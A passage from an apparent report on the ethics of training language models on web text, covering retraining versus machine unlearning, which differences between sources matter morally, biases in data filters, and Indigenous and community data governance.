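In words, someone who received the edited model could not tell it from one that had never trained on the text. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities instead of requiring identical models. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, stress that giving matching answers to a list of test questions isn't enough.

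Retraining a leading model for each withdrawal request would cost far too much. But developers train new models regularly and could collect the requests and apply them to the next one. Owen's deleted post would then be absent from the next model's training data, while the current model stayed in use for some months or years.

Even perfect retraining removes only the text in question. If another member quoted Owen's post, the new model can learn the same thing from the quotation. It may also infer facts that no remaining text states, as a model apparently did in Sindlinger and colleagues' test.

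### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to approximate retraining by making a short series of changes to the finished model. Many methods lower a combined score of roughly this form:

combined score = a × (forgetting score) + b × (error on text to keep)

The numbers a and b set the balance between forgetting and keeping. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forgetting score is the negative of the model's prediction error on the unwanted text. Lowering the score therefore makes the model worse at predicting that text, the reverse of ordinary training. The error can rise without limit, so someone has to decide when to stop, and continuing too long damages unrelated abilities.

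More careful methods apply the forgetting step mainly to the words that matter. To find those words, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide the nouns in a question, check which words of the answer become much more or less likely, and combine this with a measure of the model's uncertainty. For a question about Owen's sister, "Huntington's" would probably be selected, unlike "has". In models of up to about 8 billion parameters, their versions forgot better and did less damage than methods that treat all words alike.

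One of their two tests uses facts about fictitious authors, which researchers first teach a model in a short extra stage of training. They can then easily train a comparison model without those facts. Removing the facts is also much easier than removing a post that appeared once, years earlier, among trillions of other tokens in a model's training data.

Several results suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. Wu and Zhou describe an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but later analysis found traces of the books in the model. They also report that output filters, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, remain vulnerable to attempts to extract the information. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning can activate word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. A model that no longer recites a chapter may therefore recite it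 again after further training, perhaps for an unrelated purpose.

Xu and colleagues distinguish suppression, which stops a model from giving an answer, from removal, which eliminates the text's influence. A refusal is evidence only of suppression. Average accuracy can look fine even when a determined attack can still recover a secret, and how successful a method appears depends on which text is to be forgotten and which attack is tried. A product may also keep copies outside the model, in a search index or a stored conversation, and use them in its answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone can't show that a whole system has forgotten a text.

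The request itself raises a problem for people like Owen's sister. To make a model forget her illness, the developer needs either the original posts or a statement of the fact. It would have to search its corpus for texts about her, and the next model would still learn from any it missed. The developer would also create a new record connecting her to the disease, which it would have to protect and then delete.

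### What each method can honour

The methods differ most in whether they can respond to a writer who changes her mind. A developer that knows about a refusal in time can always leave the text out before training, at a cost that was small in the experiments on robots.txt. The table assumes that provenance is good enough for the developer to find the texts concerned:

| Method | Refusal before training | Withdrawal after training | Credit | Secrecy | Main cost |
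|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text only | Yes, because silence counts as no | Only in the next model | A list of sources, but rarely credit for an answer | No, since a licence doesn't cover other people's secrets | Less text, especially informal writing and languages other than English |
| Lower weight | No | No | No | A little, through less memorisation | Very small |
| Masking words | No | No | No | Partly, if the developer masks the right words | Finding the words |
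| Source labels | No | No | Not by themselves | No, and they might help someone call up a site's text | Weaker results on some short prompts |
| Training to cite | No | No | Partly, in small experiments | No, because it points readers to the text | Extra training with repeated text |
| Separate modules | Yes, if the owner contributes no module | Yes, for a whole module | Possibly for the owner, by recording which modules an answer used | Partly, because the owner keeps the text but some can leak | More computing for every answer |
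| Full retraining | Yes | Yes, apart from copies elsewhere | No | Yes, for the text removed | A complete training run |
| Unlearning | No, it comes too late | Not reliably | No | Not reliably, because hidden text can come back | Some damage to other abilities, and repeated testing |

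## Which differences of source should matter morally

A developer with complete records and all of these methods would still have to decide which texts to treat differently. Most of the differences it can see don't matter morally. How quickly a page loaded, for instance, makes no difference to its author. A difference matters if it changes what the developer owes somebody. Asking, crediting, paying and protecting are separate duties, so a difference may change one without changing the others.

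### What the writer chose

A licence is the easiest difference to defend as morally relevant, because the person with the right to set terms has set them. If it allows any reuse, the developer doesn't need to ask and usually doesn't need to pay. If it requires attribution, the developer owes credit. A licence doesn't affect the duty to protect other people's secrets, because the writer can't license those. Licences also can't guide developers on most of the web, where people post without one.

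If someone has refused to let a text be used for training, the developer already has an answer and should usually leave the text alone. Often only the website hosting the text has refused, but even a writer's own refusal isn't always binding. If a government published its laws with a notice forbidding AI training, developers could reasonably ignore it, because citizens are entitled to study the law with whatever tools they like. A company's safety warnings are a similar case. A refusal seems to count most when the text is the writer's own creation or her own affair, and less when other people need the text because the writer has power over them.

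Parts of the same page can serve different purposes, and developers can owe different duties for each. Brown and colleagues mention a programmer who put a name, address and phone number on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that people could get in touch. Researchers later extracted the details from a language model. People put code on GitHub partly so that others can learn from it, so purpose weakens the duty to ask before using the code but strengthens the duty to protect the phone number. Purpose is a poor guide, though, to what belongs in a training corpus. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) mentions a Moscow-based network called Pravda that flooded search engines and web crawlers with 3.6 million articles in 2024. Those articles would easily pass a test based on whether the publisher wanted crawlers to have the text.

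The expected audience mostly affects the duty to protect, since on Nissenbaum's account a text can leave its proper setting even if it was never secret. The number of readers isn't a reliable measure of how widely a text was meant to be shared. As Brown and colleagues point out, more than 300 journalists kept the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, to themselves for a year, while a blogger with six readers may have hoped for a huge audience. Also, if developers owed less to people who expected scraping, they could reduce what they owe by scraping so much that everybody came to expect it. It is fairer to go by the audience the writer was addressing than by the readers she had become resigned to.

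### Who the writer is

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, collected 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers to study a filter for training data. They didn't train a language model on the articles or release the text, because the writers and many of the people in the stories were minors. School newspapers are public and their reporters presumably want readers, so age was the only reason for holding back. Age changes the duty to ask, because a child's consent isn't enough, and it strengthens the duty to protect. But the students who wrote in 2010 are in their thirties now and can decide for themselves. Vulnerability in adults is harder to handle, because treating everyone who writes about depression as unable to decide would be insulting. Developers should accept explicit consent from these writers, but they shouldn't treat silence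 as consent.

A writer who earns her living from writing can lose more to a model than one who doesn't, which strengthens her claim to payment. It doesn't give her a greater right to be asked for permission, because a retired judge who writes detective stories for pleasure has as much say over them as a professional has over hers. Even for payment, dependence on writing income is an awkward test, since it favours people who have already succeeded and gives nothing to a poet who never managed to earn a living. Developers also can't tell who depends on writing for income, though a collecting society might.

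A developer can't consult a dead writer, and most of the reason to pay her is gone. Her heirs usually hold the copyright for 70 years after her death, but they may want something she wouldn't have wanted. The duty to credit her weakens less, because people care how others will remember them, and so does the duty to protect the living people she wrote about. Some communities also continue their relationship with the writer. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), an article by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, describes caring for recordings as part of a relationship between ancestors and the living. Many of the elders in the station's archive have died, and the station thinks of them as still guiding its work.

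Some texts come from settings with their own rules, such as a support forum whose members agree not to repeat each other's stories. A developer never agreed to that rule, but it benefits from the members' trust in the rule, because they might not have written so frankly otherwise. The members have a stake in the rule as a group, which changes whom the developer should ask for permission. But the rule can't be an absolute bar to using the texts, because a forum for fraudsters could adopt the same one, and moderators often write rules without consulting members.

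### Four texts side by side

Suppose a developer is considering four texts as training data. The first is a newspaper's investigation of a care home, which only subscribers can read. The second is Wikipedia's article on kidney stones. The third is a support forum post by someone who has since deleted her account. The fourth is the diary that a blogger called Joan kept under her own name until she died of cancer in 2013. It is still online and often mentions her husband and small daughter.

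| Text | Ask | Credit | Pay | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | Yes, the newspaper, which should consult its reporters | Yes, newspaper and reporter | Yes | Residents and staff who appear in it |
| Wikipedia article | No, the licence gives permission | Yes, the licence requires it | No fee, but a fair share of the cost of heavy crawling | Hardly anyone |
| Post from a deleted account | Nobody can reach the writer | No, it could expose her | Nobody to pay, though the forum could benefit | The writer and anyone she mentions |
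| Joan's diary | Her family, if the developer can find them | Yes, by name | Little, unless the family sells the diary as a book | Her husband and daughter |

The newspaper is the simplest case, because one contract can cover permission, credit and payment. That may be part of why developers have signed so many deals with publishers. But the contract does nothing for a care-home resident who spoke to the reporter and now regrets it.

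Wikipedia's licence also has a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms. Whether or not a trained model legally counts as an adaptation, the condition is morally a request for reciprocity, and a developer that publishes its model comes closer to meeting it than one that sells access to a closed model. Taken literally, though, the condition would oblige a developer that trained on a single share-alike page to release its model, even if it had good safety reasons not to. Crediting Wikipedia prominently and helping to pay for its servers would be a more proportionate return.

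Posts from deleted accounts are the hardest to interpret. Deleting a Reddit account removes the username from its posts but leaves them online. The writer may have wanted to disown what she wrote, or she may have just stopped using the site. Either way, she can no longer edit or remove the posts, so only the forum and the developer can protect her. The developer should leave the posts out or first remove anything that could identify someone.

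A developer would be wrong to apply the same caution to Joan. Nobody can get her permission either, but she signed her diary and wanted strangers to read it. Leaving it out would help to erase someone who wrote to be remembered. Her daughter's case is different, because she was a child when Joan wrote about her publicly and may now be old enough to give or refuse permission.

### The case for treating all texts alike

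These four texts alone require delicate judgements, and a corpus has billions. Developers' staff don't know most of the sites, can't interview the writers, and have a commercial interest in the answers. A single rule for all texts would avoid much of this difficulty. A developer might mask personal details, honour refusals and pay into a common fund, whatever kind of site a text came from.

Sorting sources by moral claims can also exclude some people's writing more than others'. Most of the evidence is indirect because it concerns filters for quality or offensiveness, but it shows how this can happen when developers use a rough signal to choose training data.

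Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and popular web articles. Among school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. In opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. A short first-person post like Ruth's is at a disadvantage on both counts. The scores also didn't correspond to ratings of news sites' factual accuracy or to literary prizes.

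*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of whom filters remove. It examined 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. The researchers ran ten filters on a page from each site. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter like GPT-3's removed 33 per cent of those by home inspectors. Another, meant to keep only English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed Eastern Asian pages were in English but contained Asian names, or gave the same text in two languages.

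In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 public corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up only 0.007 per cent of documents in one corpus, and 13 of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to remove it than to remove mainstream white English. The loss can be even greater for languages that people mainly speak rather than write. Altemir Marinas and colleagues report that the Swiss researchers' filtered web collection has about 5,600 times as much German as Swiss German (634 gigabytes against 113 megabytes).

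Filters for offensive content affect the people described as well as the writers. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A list of sexual words accounted for 77 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. Two readers also can't settle what counts as harmful. None of the filters was designed to detect private information, so a filter could remove a film review that mentions a drag queen and keep a stranger's medical history.

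Some evidence points the other way. Lucy and colleagues found that filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although they had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. One set of rules removed 25.9 per cent of pages by individuals and 28.3 per cent of those by organisations. The link between low scores and low-prestige jobs was small, and a country's wealth made no significant difference. A developer may not need quality filters at all. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats their value as an open question and gives examples of developers that did without them, including one that concentrated on removing duplicates instead.

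Sorting sources by moral claims could have worse results than these filters. If a developer kept only licensed newspapers, openly licensed reference works and government documents, it would respect many writers' wishes, but its corpus would be almost entirely formal prose. The model would be worst at understanding people who write informally, many of whom can't easily pay for a human adviser. Refusals by reliable news sites already skew the mix of sources, and a strict rule about forums would skew it further.

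But putting more of a group's text into a corpus doesn't necessarily benefit the group. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to read the texts in one corpus that seemed to contain African American Language. Of the texts that did contain it, 51 per cent seemed unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the style to sell things. The researchers also warn that including more of the language without its speakers' consent can increase the risk to the speakers' privacy. They cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, so people may want a model that understands them without imitating them.

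A uniform rule also treats people unequally when their risks differ. Masking phone numbers everywhere protects a plumber's customers but does nothing for Owen's sister. The case for uniformity therefore better supports a common minimum with only a few exceptions, based on things a developer can check, such as a licence, a refusal, a deleted account, or a site devoted to illness or to children. If the exceptions remove much of some group's writing, the developer can pay its members to contribute text, which would be fairer than taking their confessions.

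### Who should decide

Developers now make most of these choices, and hosts make others for their own reasons. An individual writer has the best claim to decide about her own words, but one person's consent doesn't seem enough for a language or for stories that a whole people shares. Indigenous peoples have done some of the most developed work on this problem.

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll et al., 2020) sets out four principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them, including data about their languages, and govern how others collect and use it. People who work with the data should support Indigenous self-determination and put Indigenous rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which promotes the principles, objects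 that the open data movement encourages sharing while ignoring history and power differences.

Te Hiku Media is the best-known example in AI. Five tribes own it, and it has recorded elders and community meetings in Māori for more than thirty years. Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2018 it won public funding to build speech recognition for the language. It has turned down companies that wanted to buy the recordings, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, makes Te Hiku a caretaker of the data instead of its owner. Any benefit must return to the people the data came from, and Te Hiku decides requests for access by Māori custom. It doesn't publish the data openly because, it argues in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, most Māori lack the resources to profit from open technology and outsiders would gain most.

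Community governance does not have to restrict access. *Swivuriso* (2025) presents a collection of South African speech under an open licence, with guidance on responsible use. *Mafoko* (2025) describes a set of South African word lists whose licence gives African researchers easy access and requires users to credit contributors and return value to them. The licence in *The Esethu Framework* (2025) requires proceeds to fund more data in the same language, which creates fairly paid work for its speakers. The group behind *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) decides commercial requests one at a time. These communities have similar aims but chose different terms, which is a good reason for outsiders not to choose for them.

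A community can control only the data it holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and transcribes Māori among many other languages. Members of Te Hiku's team responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). New Zealand law doesn't protect the station's own database either, according to a 2024 Newsroom report summarised in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*. Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that in the United States a tribe's authority stops at its borders and companies have no legal duty to pay for language data. Only legislatures can bind a developer that hasn't signed an agreement, but they answer to majorities, and most of these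 languages belong to minorities.

Collective authority can also go too far. New Zealand's official guidance, data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI*, advises businesses not to train AI on Māori data without explicit permission, and defines such data as information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. Read literally, that definition would cover a newspaper's report on a tribal council's finances, which the council shouldn't be able to keep out of a training corpus. A community has a much stronger claim to control recordings that elders entrusted to their own station. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku also gets each speaker's full consent, and contributors keep ownership of what they gave. The community's authority there adds to the individual's without replacing it, which seems right. A tribe may reasonably refuse to release its archive,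 but it would need a much better reason to stop a Māori novelist from licensing her own book.

Hosts can also share decisions with a community. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, gave Te Hiku access to archive recordings on the conditions that nobody profits from the access, the recordings have already aired without restrictions, and any new use is agreed (RNZ, 2024).

The UK Data Service considers the CARE principles' emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control relevant beyond Indigenous data, and Owen's forum could adopt some of these principles. Members could vote on whether to license the archive and which details to remove beforehand. They would have less authority than a tribe, because a forum is a voluntary group with changing members, whereas Indigenous peoples have a right to control their cultural heritage under a 2007 United Nations declaration. A vote should therefore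 never override a member who says no. It also couldn't waive the protection of Owen's sister, who isn't a member. Legislatures should protect people like her, since no voter is obliged to speak for her.

A search tool that let Ruth find her own post in a corpus would also let a forum's moderators, or a station like Te Hiku, look up their pages before training starts. Such a tool is practical, since Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of the Swiss collection, including web addresses, and every search took less than two seconds.
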